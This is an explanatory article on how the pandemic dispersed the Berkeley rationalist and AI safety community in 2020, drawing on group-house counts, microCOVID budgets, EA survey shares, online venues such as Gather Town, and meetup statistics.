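# Pandemic-era dispersal and remote work in the rationalist and AI safety communities

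## Why had rationalists and AI safety workers gathered in Berkeley by 2020?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who share an interest in clear reasoning and a worry that advanced artificial intelligence could do humanity serious and perhaps irreversible harm. It developed online, but by early 2020 several hundred of its members lived in or near Berkeley, California. Many of the small organisations working on AI safety (research, evaluation, policy and training meant to prevent such harm) were there too. The COVID-19 pandemic scattered many of these people, and for about a year they debated moving the community's centre. It stayed where it was, and from 2021 new shared offices and fast-growing AI companies drew people back to the San Francisco Bay Area. How much the scattering harmed the community depends on what people had gained from living close together.

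The usual origin story of the rationalist community, as Asterisk's *Rat Traps* tells it, starts in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about cognitive biases and now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, spun off the forum LessWrong in 2009. He was already working on AI risk at a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A second nonprofit from the same circle, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran workshops on reasoning. By 2019, MIRI, CFAR and the small team that ran LessWrong all had offices in Berkeley. Many rationalists also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

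AI safety was a small field at the time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steered graduates towards careers in AI safety and a few other areas, had the equivalent of 12.6 full-time staff at the end of 2018, according to its annual review. Many of the field's employers were in Berkeley and San Francisco. *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), a LessWrong post by mingyuan, opened the debate about leaving in September 2020, and one commenter named OpenAI, MIRI, CHAI and BAIR as the organisations that kept the community in the area. OpenAI was in San Francisco. CHAI is a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and BAIR is the university's general AI laboratory. England had a rival cluster, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom running the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and DeepMind headquartered in London.

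### The first arrivals

MIRI's predecessor moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, four years before LessWrong existed. The institute said it wanted to stay in better contact with donors and to find staff and collaborators, according to *The SF Bay Area*, a page on LessWrong's wiki. Its announcement mentioned Silicon Valley but not Berkeley or any community to join.

Money also helped bring GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from New York to San Francisco. GiveWell (2013) reported that it had completed the move that February, with five full-time employees, and was sharing an office with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The two organisations were already exchanging confidential material and trying out joint screening of job applicants. An earlier post, now on the website of Coefficient Giving, gave this close coordination as one reason for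 the planned move. GiveWell was not an AI safety organisation, and its office was across the bay from Berkeley, but its partnership with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which became the largest funder of AI safety work.

Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who writes as Raemon, wrote in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019) that large organisations need to be near the billionaires who fund them, that small organisations need to deal with the large ones, and that anyone hoping to work for either, or to found something new, needs to be near both. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* more briefly cites founders' effects and "funder's effects".

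Some organisations chose to leave. 80,000 Hours arrived in stages during 2016 and 2017, with visas for the whole team only by April 2017, and moved back to Britain in 2019. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix* (2020) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, had also decided to close its Berkeley office. The Centre expected to save time and money, and more of its staff were now in Britain. Both organisations had started in Oxford, so founder effects also drew them back to Britain.

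### Jobs, houses and more jobs

With MIRI and CFAR in Berkeley, the community's growth there became self-reinforcing. Employers brought people to town, and the newcomers rented large houses together. Housemates and neighbours heard about job openings, changed employers without moving and started projects together, some of which became employers. The evidence for each step is mostly testimony from people who lived there, and it is stronger for some steps than for others.

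The easiest explanation to accept is that employers drew people. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, first moved to the Bay because MIRI and CFAR were there, according to mingyuan's second post, *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020). CFAR's 2017 impact report, cited in *The SF Bay Area*, found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a workshop participant's "expected impact" had gone up. This correlation doesn't show that moving caused the increase, because people willing to move for a cause would probably have done more for it anyway.

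Group houses, homes that unrelated adults share, made the area affordable. One commenter under *The rationalist community's location problem* put the cost of living in one at about $12,000 a year. Another had lived in North Oakland for six years, in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in only one of those homes. Some houses cost more. A 2017 notice advertised a three-bedroom house on Ward Street, which was becoming the centre of the Berkeley scene, for $4,100 a month, or nearly $1,400 a room. The person advertising it wanted "rationalist-adjacent people" as tenants, so that as many members as possible could live near each other. A friend of Arnold's who had lived in both New York and Berkeley felt that in New York he went to "rationality club" once a week, while in Berkeley he lived in a small village and met people he knew on the way to the grocery store.

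Living like this was said to make it easier to change jobs and start things. For job changes, mingyuan could point to herself and Habryka, who had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, though not the same four. She also passed on an argument from Adam Scholl, another community member, that the Bay's many well-paid jobs gave people "lines of retreat". Somebody who joined a tiny nonprofit and hated it could find other work without losing their friends or their home, which made joining less risky.

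The main example among new projects is LessWrong 2.0, Habryka's relaunch of LessWrong, which had declined by the middle of the decade. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched the site if he hadn't known Vaniver, another member, socially. Vaniver laid the groundwork for the revival while living in Austin, Texas, and flew in for CFAR reunions and winter celebrations. He moved to the Bay in October 2016 for a job at MIRI, and Habryka's decision firmed up at a New Year's house party a few months later. Occasional visits were enough to start developing the idea, and living in the same city made it easier to commit to it. Vaniver was unsure whether video calls would have worked as well.

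The people already in Berkeley also drew employers, partly because organizations there could share resources. MIRI and CFAR shared a senior figure, Anna Salamon, and LessWrong depended on CFAR for much of its administration, so a new project could borrow help it could not yet afford. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the Bay Area a terrible place to live in many ways, but he argued in a comment on mingyuan's first post that MIRI would still find it easier to attract a top programmer to the Bay Area than to Phoenix or Montevideo. Some of the field's knowledge was also hard to get elsewhere. One LessWrong commenter complained in the late 2010s that in-person discussion, at CFAR workshops for example, had "far outstripped" what anyone had written up.

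Work was only part of the attraction. In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), Sarah Constantin judged that the Berkeley community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos" and described it as a haven for people who did not fit in elsewhere. Arnold thought people came for a home among like-minded people (the village) and for a chance to help secure humanity's future (the mission). He thought the village depended on the mission for its energy, and that the mission had received nearly all the deliberate effort. The two overlapped in people's lives. Mingyuan's *Bay Solstice 2019 Retrospective* (2020) describes how three volunteers with day jobs spent most of a year preparing the community's 2019 winter celebration, where MIRI's executive director gave one of the speeches.

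Another explanation is that many of these people were programmers, and programmers earn the most in the Bay Area. One commenter under the September 2020 post said his high-paying job was the main reason he had lived there for many years, and guessed that about half of LessWrong's community worked in software. A reply to *Location Discussion Takeaways* argued that even if MIRI had always been in Oxford, there would still have been communities in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle, though the Bay Area's might have centred on San Francisco. That seems right, and the two explanations are compatible. Software salaries explain why many sympathetic people lived in the Bay Area, and MIRI and CFAR explain why they concentrated in Berkeley and why the city attracted people from elsewhere.

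Some members urged others to move to the Bay Area. In 2018, mingyuan wrote that moving there was one of the best things a person could do about existential risk. A year later, Arnold recommended it mainly to people who already had housemates or a relevant job lined up, or who would put real effort into building the community. The moves also hurt groups in other cities. Evan Gaensbauer reported in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) that Seattle's group had lost at least half a dozen members, including organisers, in under two years and was still losing people to Berkeley.

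### How many people were there?

Nobody took a census. The most careful figure comes from a footnote in *Location Discussion Takeaways*, where mingyuan counted about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and about 8 in San Francisco. She assumed that five people lived in each and that about half the community lived in such houses:

$$N = \frac{\text{houses} \times \text{people per house}}{\text{share living in group houses}} = \frac{38 \times 5}{0.5} = 380$$

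In the body of the post she rounded this up to "at least 400", because she thought the calculation probably came out low.

The house count is the most reliable input because she knew the scene well, though she could only count houses she had heard of. The other two inputs, the number of people per house and the share of members living in group houses, are guesses, and changing them changes the total considerably. With four people per house, the total falls to about 300, and with six it rises to about 460. If 40% of members lived in group houses instead of half, the total is 475, and if 60% did, it is about 317. Varying both gives a range from about 250, with four people per house and a 60% share, to 570, with six people and a 40% share.

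In May 2019 Arnold wrote of "the 300 people here", and in September 2020 mingyuan referred in passing to "our ~300-person community". Neither explained the number, and since the two moved in the same circles, their agreement is weak evidence for it. It may not conflict with the later estimate, because both writers were describing Berkeley, and the same calculation for the 30 Berkeley houses alone gives exactly 300.

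As a check, mingyuan pointed to ticket sales for the Bay Area's Winter Solstice, an annual evening of songs and speeches that is the community's main holiday. The organisers sold nearly 300 tickets in 2019, which she took as a sign that 380 was too low, presumably because not every member goes. But the planetarium had only 240 seats and an overflow room, and *Bay Winter Solstice seating scarcity* (2020), Arnold's appeal for help in gauging demand for the next Solstice, describes several years in which venue size limited attendance. The sales figure therefore mostly reflects the venue's capacity. Arnold knew of about ten people who would have come or brought others if seats had seemed less scarce, so unmet demand may have been modest, though he had heard from them only through his own Facebook page.

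The ticket buyers were not all rationalists either. *Bay Area Winter Solstice 2019* (2019) announces a gathering that the rationality and effective altruism communities organised together. Ticket sales are also a poor measure of growth. *Bay Area Solstice 2015* (2015) reports that more than a hundred people came in 2014, and *2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice* (2016) gives a planned attendance of 300 in a Berkeley theatre hall, which suggests rapid growth in the middle of the decade. After that, the planetarium's capacity capped ticket sales, so they can't show whether the growth continued.

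These figures support an estimate of several hundred people, but not a much more precise one. They don't show how many of those people worked on AI safety, which matters more for judging how the dispersal affected the field. The 380 includes programmers at large technology companies who lived in group houses, but not safety researchers at OpenAI who lived with a spouse and never read LessWrong. No published count separates the two groups.

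The estimate also gives little information about how closely people were tied to one another. mingyuan recalled that several attempts, made for fun, to draw every social and professional tie in the community had always produced a connected graph, and she concluded that no group could leave without disrupting the whole. But a graph is connected as long as some chain of acquaintances links any two people, so a connected community can still lose a whole branch without the rest noticing. People who draw such a graph from memory also tend to leave out anyone they do not know. Her housing figures are better evidence of how vulnerable the community was. On her assumptions, about 190 people, half of the total, lived in 38 shared houses, and a household of five unrelated adults can break up as soon as two or three of them decide to leave.

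## How far did the Berkeley community disperse during the pandemic?

Most of Berkeley's rationalists seem to have left during 2020, and most of their group houses closed. The evidence is mainly testimony from people who stayed. Nobody has published a count of how many left or later came back, so the scale has to be inferred from rough estimates and surveys designed for other purposes.

### The first months

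Benjamin Shaya, a Google engineer, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science* that people at Ibasho, a group house in San Francisco's Mission district, had friends in biosecurity who were sounding the alarm about the virus in January and February 2020. Rationalists later took some pride in having seen the pandemic coming. Yarrow's *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* disputes that they did, comparing the dates of LessWrong posts with public events. On 25 February, the day San Francisco declared a state of emergency, someone asked on LessWrong when CFAR should cancel its in-person workshop. The site's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned Americans of severe disruption. Yarrow seems right about the website, but forum posts are a poor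 record of what people were doing at home.

San Francisco ordered residents to shelter in place on 16 March, and California followed three days later. Some houses were still working out their own rules. One commenter on mingyuan's *takeaways from one year of lockdown* (2021) had been coordinating precautions in a house spreadsheet but stopped when the order came, assuming it replaced the house's rules.

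These households were more unusual in how long they stayed strict than in how early they started. In the same discussion, mingyuan said she had kept asking herself whether she could manage another month or two, and never whether she wanted to live like that for a year. Another participant left the Bay community partly because of "an enormous amount of social pressure" to be cautious. Such caution may have been less common than it appears from the discussion. One reader, who had kept going to restaurants and taken several holidays, suspected that the most cautious people were also the most vocal.

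### Why living near friends lost its value

In *The rationalist community's location problem*, mingyuan gave three reasons why people no longer needed to be in Berkeley: work and school were remote, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and "you can't see your friends anyway". The third reason is less obvious, since many of these people lived with their friends or a short walk from them. The microCOVID calculator, an online tool that Ibasho residents built, helps explain that reason.

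Ibasho's residents had spent about four months negotiating what each person could do. They made rules, and then everyone wanted an exception, for a dentist, a haircut or a first date. Catherine Olsson, an AI safety researcher who lived there, proposed giving each person a risk budget to use as they liked. She and a software engineer in the house spent two months on the research, and the group released the calculator at the end of August 2020.

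One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The microCOVID Project's *We measure the riskiness of interactions in "microCOVIDs"* gives the example of an indoor coffee with a friend when one person in 1,000 is infected, which carries a risk of about 60 microCOVIDs, or roughly 1 in 17,000. The household decided that nobody should run more than a 1% risk of infection in a year, which is 10,000 microCOVIDs, or 192 a week. The microCOVID Project rounds this to about 200 a week for the public. Adding up small risks slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where more than one exposure would have caused infection, but the error is tiny at this level. A full year at 200 a week adds up to 10,400 microCOVIDs, or 1.04%, while the exact probability is 1.03%.

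That budget is for someone who lives alone. People who share a house also take on part of each other's risk. The microCOVID Project's *Using the Risk Tracker with your household/pod* assumes that an infected person has a 30% chance of infecting each housemate. Suppose that *N* people share a house and each takes on *B* microCOVIDs outside it. Each of them then bears their own *B* plus 30% of *B* from each of the other *N* − 1. If the total may not exceed *R*, the most that each person can spend outside is:

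$$B = \frac{R}{1 + 0.3\,(N-1)}$$

For a house of nine, this is 10,000 / 3.4, or about 2,940 microCOVIDs a year. The makers' announcement, *microCOVID.org*, rounds it to 3,000, about 58 a week. Their white paper gives 2,400 for the same house, probably because it assumes a different transmission rate. The project's *Q&A* uses 40%, and the formula then gives 2,381. Both rates may have been too high, since Stanford Health Policy's *SHP COVID Modeling Project Probes Secondary COVID Transmissions* reports that a Stanford team put the chance of infecting a household member at about 17%. The table applies the formula to all three rates.

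| People in the house | Weekly budget each at 17% transmission | At 30% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| 3 | 144 | 120 | 107 |
| 5 | 114 | 87 | 74 |
| 9 | 81 | 57 | 46 |

On the project's main assumption, someone living alone could have three indoor coffees a week, while someone in a house of nine could have slightly less than one. Even at the Stanford rate, each person in the larger house had less than half as much freedom as someone living alone. Some houses were much stricter than Ibasho. The makers knew of one that allowed 4 microCOVIDs a week, so a single coffee would have used up fifteen weeks' allowance.

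Seeing a friend in another house also put housemates at risk. If one of the nine went for that coffee, each of the other eight took on 30% of the risk, or 18 microCOVIDs. Merging two houses into one bubble could be worse, because everyone was then exposed to the risks of everyone else's shopping and travel. For people who went out a fair amount, the project thought it could be safer for one resident to visit a partner alone, in the partner's room with the door closed. The rules therefore discouraged people from dropping in on each other, which had made a dense neighbourhood of group houses valuable.

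Reputation made the rules even stricter. Shaya told IEEE Spectrum that in his community a person's riskiness "became almost a currency". One commenter under *takeaways from one year of lockdown* avoided riskier people mainly because fewer of the other members would have been willing to see him if he hadn't. He realised he was putting the same pressure on everyone else. A group like this can end up with stricter rules than most of its members would choose for themselves.

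### Why large houses had more trouble

Larger houses also had more to negotiate. Another participant in that discussion, who lived with only a spouse, had needed one conversation to agree on bike rides, and thought that the amount of negotiation in a group house grew "literally exponentially". It grows more slowly than that. If each resident wants one exception and needs everyone else's consent, a couple needs 2 consents, a house of five needs 20 and a house of ten needs 90.

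People's experiences fit this pattern. One person in a house of about five found the negotiations annoying but manageable, and was glad of the company. The house where mingyuan lived began with about ten people, including couples, old friends, recent arrivals and a squatter the others were trying to evict. She felt that hugging a friend from another house of that size was not worth "dragging 20 people into it". The budgets did not settle the matter, because neither housemates nor the friends who sent her their spreadsheets logged their microCOVIDs reliably.

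The calculator helped some houses. A commenter under *microCOVID.org* credited it with "group house harmony", because residents could agree on one risk budget and stop arguing about each activity. Ibasho's written rules had spread earlier. Kaleidoscope, a San Francisco house of eight adults, based its own agreement partly on them and partly on a protocol descended from one at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. But the calculator came out at the end of August 2020, and by September most of the rationalist houses mingyuan knew had already moved or dissolved.

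Rationalists may have been unusually cautious, but shared houses outside the community had similar trouble. The Bold Italic, a San Francisco magazine, reported that many of the city's co-ops had emptied as people with weak immune systems left, along with people who disagreed with their housemates about the risks. One resident of the Kaleidoscope co-op said she had "literally never seen this much conflict in seven years", but added that it was not that bad. Another large co-op, 20Mission, estimated that only about 75% of its rooms were taken.

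Each departure also raised the rent for those who stayed. In the three-bedroom Ward Street house, one empty room would have raised each remaining tenant's share from nearly $1,400 a month to $2,050. Once offices had closed and tenants could no longer see their friends, they had less reason to pay the extra.

### How many houses closed, and how many people left?

The earliest accounts are from September 2020. In one, mingyuan wrote that most of the houses she knew had moved or dissolved and that former Berkeley rationalists were scattered around the world, though "a fair number" had stayed, mostly in the hope that their friends would return. In the other, an editor of *The SF Bay Area* added a warning that COVID-19 had caused many people to move and that the page's description might no longer be accurate. Neither source gave numbers, but both were written while people were leaving, so they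 were not influenced by hindsight.

In *reflections on lockdown, two years out* (2023), mingyuan wrote that three quarters of the group houses closed in 2020 and never reopened, and that "probably less than 25%" of the hundreds of rationalists in Berkeley stayed during lockdown. Everyone who worked at MIRI had left the city, and the institute was considering a permanent move. CFAR had "all but stopped existing". Her eight-room house was down to three residents at one point, and they considered giving it up more than once.

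Combined with her earlier estimates, these fractions give rough numbers. If Berkeley had about 30 group houses with five people each, 22 or 23 of them closed and about 110 people had to find somewhere else to live. If the community numbered about 300, fewer than 75 stayed. The seven or eight remaining houses would have held fewer than 40 people even when full, and hers was more than half empty.

The two fractions agree, but they come from one person's memory, and she may have inferred the second from the first. Closed houses are also an imperfect measure of departures. One commenter under *takeaways from one year of lockdown* thought that "lots of people" had regrouped into smaller houses, some of which could have been a few streets away. Another had found the negotiations so stressful that he rented a place to live alone, but he didn't mention whether he had left the area. Also, mingyuan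 assumed that about half the community had never lived in group houses. Couples and people with their own leases had less reason to leave, and they were easier to overlook when nobody was meeting. The estimate that three quarters left is therefore plausible but could easily be too high, though only a very large error would mean that the dispersal was minor.

There is little information about where people went. In her 2023 post, mingyuan remembered people going back to their families or to "the middle of nowhere". One couple moved to Washington, DC, and someone else went to a cabin just close enough to town for grocery deliveries.

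The closures also took away places to meet. REACH, a community space in Berkeley, closed during the pandemic. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, written before then, describes how hard it was for newcomers to join in when so much socialising took place in private group houses. By the end of 2020, most of those houses had closed too, and social life had largely moved online.

### What surveys show

Surveys are the only evidence that does not depend on a few people's memories, but the community's own survey was too small in 2020 to measure dispersal. LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results* lists 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. Even if a tenth of the 2020 respondents had lived in the Bay Area, that would have been only six people. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten has a much larger readership, and *ACX Survey Results 2024* covers 5,981 respondents. But that survey has no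 pre-pandemic baseline, and most of the blog's readers were never part of the Berkeley community.

The surveys of effective altruists are more useful. They cover an overlapping group, and they asked where people lived both before and after 2020.

| Survey year | Respondents in the Bay Area | Respondents in London |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9% | 7% |
| 2019 | 9% | 7% |
| 2020 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| 2022 | 6.2% | 7.3% |
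| 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The Bay Area's share of respondents fell by nearly a third between the 2019 and 2020 EA Surveys, and the timing is consistent with dispersal during the pandemic. People answered Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* in September and October of that year. According to *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), the next survey was open until the end of December, which was well into the dispersal. If the roughly 2,000 respondents in each year had been random samples, a fall that large would be unlikely to come from chance alone. Growth in other countries explains little of it, because the combined share of the United States and Britain fell only from 55% to 53%, according to figures in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*.

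The samples were not random, however. Elsey and Moss warn in *EA Survey 2024* that a hub's share can depend heavily on how hard local organisers push people to respond, and that changes in these shares should not be read as direct evidence of growth or decline. Berkeley had fewer organisers in late 2020, so the survey may have missed people who were still there. A lower share is also compatible with a larger community. The 2020 percentage represents about 136 Bay Area respondents out of the 2,166 valid responses Rethink Priorities collected. The percentage was almost the same in *EA Survey 2022*, but represents about 221 of that survey's 3,567 respondents.

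London also went through lockdowns, but its share dipped in 2020 and had recovered by 2022, while the Bay Area's stayed down. This suggests that some of the Bay Area's loss was lasting, at least relative to other places. The surveys did not follow individuals from one year to the next, so they do not show whether the people who left in 2020 stayed away.

General housing and population statistics are even less helpful. San Francisco rents had fallen 27% in a year by early 2021, which shows that many other people were leaving the city and that returning had become cheaper. Alameda County, which includes Berkeley, has well over 1.6 million residents, so its population would have fallen by less than 0.02% if all 300 of Berkeley's rationalists had left.

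### Who came back?

By the late spring of 2021, the reasons for the strictest rules were disappearing. The calculator's developers were vaccinated and winding the project down. At the end of August, about 125 people came to an Astral Codex Ten meetup on the Berkeley campus, which mingyuan helped organise. There was a local crowd again, but some of them had probably never left, and others may have been new to the area or come from elsewhere in the Bay.

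The old houses did not come back, and mingyuan thought much of the old membership had not either. In *reflections on lockdown, two years out* she wrote that the Berkeley community had died, had stayed dead for more than a year, and had then been rebuilt around "an almost entirely different set of locations, institutions, and central figures". Her account is stronger evidence about who ran the community than about who lived in Berkeley. Someone who spent a year with their parents and then moved into a different house would have been part of both the old community and the new one. Demand for housing recovered, and the house that had been down to three residents again had far more people wanting to live there than rooms.

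## Where did people meet instead, and what lasted?

By June 2020 the LessWrong team was holding online meetups on Sundays. Between 20 and 40 people usually came, according to *Inviting Curated Authors to Give 5-Min Online Talks*. Three to five authors whose posts the team had chosen as especially good each gave a five-minute talk over Zoom and answered questions. The audience then split into breakout rooms for 30 to 60 minutes. Two of the organisers published transcripts afterwards. The announcement for the 21 June session, *Online Curated LessWrong Talks*, described the event as a cross between an academic colloquium and friends chatting by a whiteboard.

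The colloquium was easier to put online than casual conversation, because everyone on a video call shares one conversation, and a breakout room only makes it smaller. For the 6 September meeting, the host dropped that week's talks, guessing that casual conversation would be more exciting. According to *Sunday September 6, 12pm (PT)*, the group met in Gather Town, with a Zoom room as backup.

Gather Town is a video-calling service that looks like an old computer game. Visitors move small figures around a map and can see and hear each other while their figures are close together. People could move between conversations, as they would at a party, without a host assigning them to rooms.

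### The Walled Garden

The LessWrong team built its own virtual world in Gather Town, called the Walled Garden. Staff worked there daily for a couple of weeks before opening it to the public with a four-hour party on 18 October 2020.

According to LessWrong's *Garden Onboarding*, the instructions for visitors, white rings on the ground marked private circles for small conversations in busy areas. Teleporters carried figures between distant parts of the map. Visitors could click on someone's name to draw a line to that person or make their own figure walk over to them. They needed headphones and a browser that accepted third-party cookies, and refreshing the page fixed many faults.

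In December LessWrong offered the Garden to people who ran local meetups and paid all the fees. Organisers could give their guests expiring invitation codes, which served as the Garden's "wall", and could list public events on a calendar that everyone in the Garden saw. The team acknowledged that this wasn't as good as meeting in person.

The most ambitious event was a New Year's Eve party that LessWrong held with Effective Altruism Anywhere, an online group. It spanned 16 hours, including a three-hour gap between the phase for Europe and the one for the Americas. The ballroom had countdowns for four time zones, a maze had poker and other games, and an area called Hell was for complaining about 2020. Nobody seems to have published an attendance figure. One guest afterwards thanked the hosts for the chance to catch up with several people privately, as guests could have done at a large group-house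 party.

The team later rebuilt the central area and invited people to a party there. The replies under *Garden Party 2.0* were enthusiastic, though they came from people who had liked the Garden enough to come back. The only improvement one visitor could think of was being able to move with a mouse.

### Singing over the internet

The Winter Solstice was harder to move online because the audience sings. Sound takes a fraction of a second to cross the internet, so people who try to sing together on an ordinary call keep falling behind each other. A group of friends solved this by writing Bucket Brigade, a program that puts the singers into a sequence of groups, or buckets. People in the second bucket hear the first and sing along slightly later, and the program passes the combined sound to the third. Singers hear only the people in earlier buckets.

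*Secular Solstice 2020* (2020) reports that about 225 people took part on 19 December 2020, more than Bucket Brigade had ever handled. Most of them were in the last bucket for each song. They could hear the singers in earlier buckets but not the others in their own, so the recordings contain far more voices than anyone heard live. *Secular Solstice Online Americas* told participants to use Chrome, preferably with a wired headset and a wired connection, and warned that the site might behave oddly while the organisers fixed bugs.

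*Welcome to Secular Solstice 2020*, the opening speech by Arnold, Altair and Vaughan (2020), greeted people in Berkeley, New York, Boston, New Hampshire and "Undisclosed Locations in the Woods". The event probably had fewer Bay Area people than the nearly 300 who had bought tickets in 2019, since guests joined from so many places, unless the count of 225 treats a household around one computer as one person.

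### Could people still meet by chance?

In Gather Town, a visitor could notice two friends talking, walk over, listen for a minute and leave. But it did much less to help people come across those friends by chance. Someone in Berkeley met people they knew while out buying groceries, whereas visitors to the Garden had to decide to open it, and were most likely to do so when there was an event. The buttons for finding and following people helped on such a large map, but using one meant deliberately seeking someone out.

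The volunteers who started the Effective Altruism (EA) Gather Town in April 2022 tried to solve this by giving people a reason to be there all day. Its founder, Sasha, wanted a place where effective altruists could work alongside each other and get to know each other. Desks were grouped into pods for up to six people, who shared a timer so that they took breaks together. A vase marked the social areas, where anyone could approach anyone else, so newcomers didn't have to guess who was free to talk. People who wanted only the feeling of an office could sit in an area where nobody could interrupt them.

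At first, no more than six people were online at once. Sasha and a few other committed users kept the space open in the background while they worked, so that a newcomer would be likely to find someone. This was necessary because keeping the space occupied through short visits takes many people. As a rough estimate, if each visitor stays for two hours a day, an average of five people online over an eight-hour working day requires 20 visitors a day (5 × 8 / 2), and five around the clock requires 60. In an office with 20 employees, most are there at the same time without anyone planning it.

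Time zones made the problem worse. In a later post, Sasha (username Arepo) wrote that anyone wanting company could usually find it from about 3am to 11am UTC on weekdays, which is evening and night in California. Someone who had left Berkeley for another part of the American West could join, but mostly after work.

Events did better. Between 60 and 80 people came to the first "unconference", an informal meeting where speakers bring unfinished ideas and ask for help. *EAGT Unconference 1* reports many useful conversations that started with people working in the space, and the organisers knew of at least two people who later met in person. They acknowledged that this evidence was weak because regulars were the most likely to answer their surveys.

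The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated how many new connections people made at its events, but its figures can't show how much was lost by meeting online. It multiplied the number of attendees by the average number of connections that survey respondents reported. All its 2020 events were virtual, and the Centre itself thought this method overstated connections at virtual events compared with physical ones.

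### Which online places lasted?

The Garden faded with no recorded formal closing. Some time after EA Gather Town opened, somebody asked on LessWrong who had built the Garden, hoping to reuse its artwork or link the two spaces with a portal. The answer, in *Who created the Less Wrong Gather Town*, was that it had been "generally inactive for awhile". That puts the decline between early 2021 and the period after April 2022. Reopening is the most likely cause, since LessWrong had built the Garden because people could not meet, and by the summer of 2021 they could. Bucket Brigade's builders had anticipated this. The day after the solstice, with vaccines arriving, *Secular Solstice 2020* predicted that the program might never handle a larger crowd.

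The Sunday talks also seem to have stopped being regular, though similar events continued elsewhere. In 2021, readers of Scott Alexander's blog could still join an online group that met for a speaker followed by "mingling".

EA Gather Town lasted longer, and its main difficulty was money. When the space opened, Gather Town's free plan allowed 25 people online at once. The company then cut the limit to 10, and the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed to pay for a capacity of 30 to 40. Later the company announced a sharp price rise and the end of the free plan. By then the space had room for 60, and Anima International, an animal welfare charity that held large staff meetings there, was covering most of the cost, according to Arepo. Individuals could still use it for free. Its group page continues to describe it as an always-on meeting place.

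EA Gather Town's survival is not surprising. The Garden was mostly a substitute for a neighbourhood, and its users went back to real neighbourhoods when they could. EA Gather Town opened after most restrictions had ended, for people who worked remotely or had no colleagues nearby, and reopening did not change that. Some of them worked for organisations that needed an online office anyway and had budgets.

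### Meeting in person again

In-person gatherings returned in 2021, and for a while many of the notable ones were in Europe. Alexander had relaunched Slate Star Codex as Astral Codex Ten early that year, and in late summer he asked readers to hold meetups around the world. He had hesitated because of the virus, but Astral Codex Ten's *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) gave readers' high vaccination rate, 97% in the United States, as one reason to go ahead. Alexander asked that only vaccinated people attend and advised against meetups in Australia.

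Scott Alexander planned to visit about 15 of the autumn 2021 Astral Codex Ten meetups, starting in Berkeley and continuing to three cities on the American East Coast and eleven in Europe (*Meetups Everywhere 2021*, 2021). CFAR, which had almost ceased to operate in Berkeley, held a European reunion from 24 to 27 September, and the organiser of the Prague meetup on 3 October hoped that some people would come to both. In October the Centre for Effective Altruism roughly doubled the capacity of its London conference within a few weeks because so many strong applicants had applied.

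These gatherings lasted a day or a long weekend, like the CFAR reunions and solstices that Vaniver had flown in from Texas to attend, and none was a new hub. A more sustained attempt at a hub began that winter, when the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for effective altruists to live and work in the Bahamas for a few months. That funding ended when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

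### Did groups outside the Bay Area grow?

The best long-running record is "Meetups Everywhere", for which Alexander advertises local meetups on his blog each year. The first round, in spring 2017, led to events in 65 cities, according to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018) lists 85 cities and one ship. In 2019 volunteers planned 111 meetups, and Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) reports that 81 organisers confirmed theirs took place.

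The lists were much longer after the pandemic began, with 170 cities in 2021 and 205 in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022). The number fell to 183 in *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023) and 171 in *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024), then rose slightly in *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025).

| Main round | Cities | Change from the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 65 (held) | |
| 2018 | 85 | +31% |
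| 2019 | 111 | +31% |
| 2021 | 170 | +53% over two years |
| 2022 | 205 | +21% |
| 2023 | 183 | −11% |
| 2024 | 171 | −7% |
| 2025 | more than 180 | at least +5% |

The jump between 2019 and 2021 looks like an effect of dispersal until one compares it with what came before. Growth of 53% over two years is about 24% a year, which is slower than in either of the two years before the pandemic. Had the list kept growing by 31% a year, it would have reached about 190 cities in 2021:

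$$111 \times 1.31^2 \approx 190$$

Two years of earlier growth are weak evidence of a trend, and the 2017 figure counts meetups that took place, while the later figures count planned ones. The 2021 figure is also slightly lower because Australia was absent. Still, the increase can be explained without the pandemic. The LessWrong team also made organising easier in 2021 by setting up an event page and an account for every organiser.

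The organisers' notes also suggest that people leaving Berkeley did not found many of the new groups. If they had, one would expect some organisers to be experienced hosts who brought friends with them. But the 2021 organiser in Sofia was not certain that there was another reader in the country. The one in Foligno had never heard of such a meeting in central Italy, and the one in Athens hoped to establish a small community. These sound like local readers trying something for the first time. A few former Berkeley residents may well have started groups elsewhere, but they would be hard to find among 170 cities.

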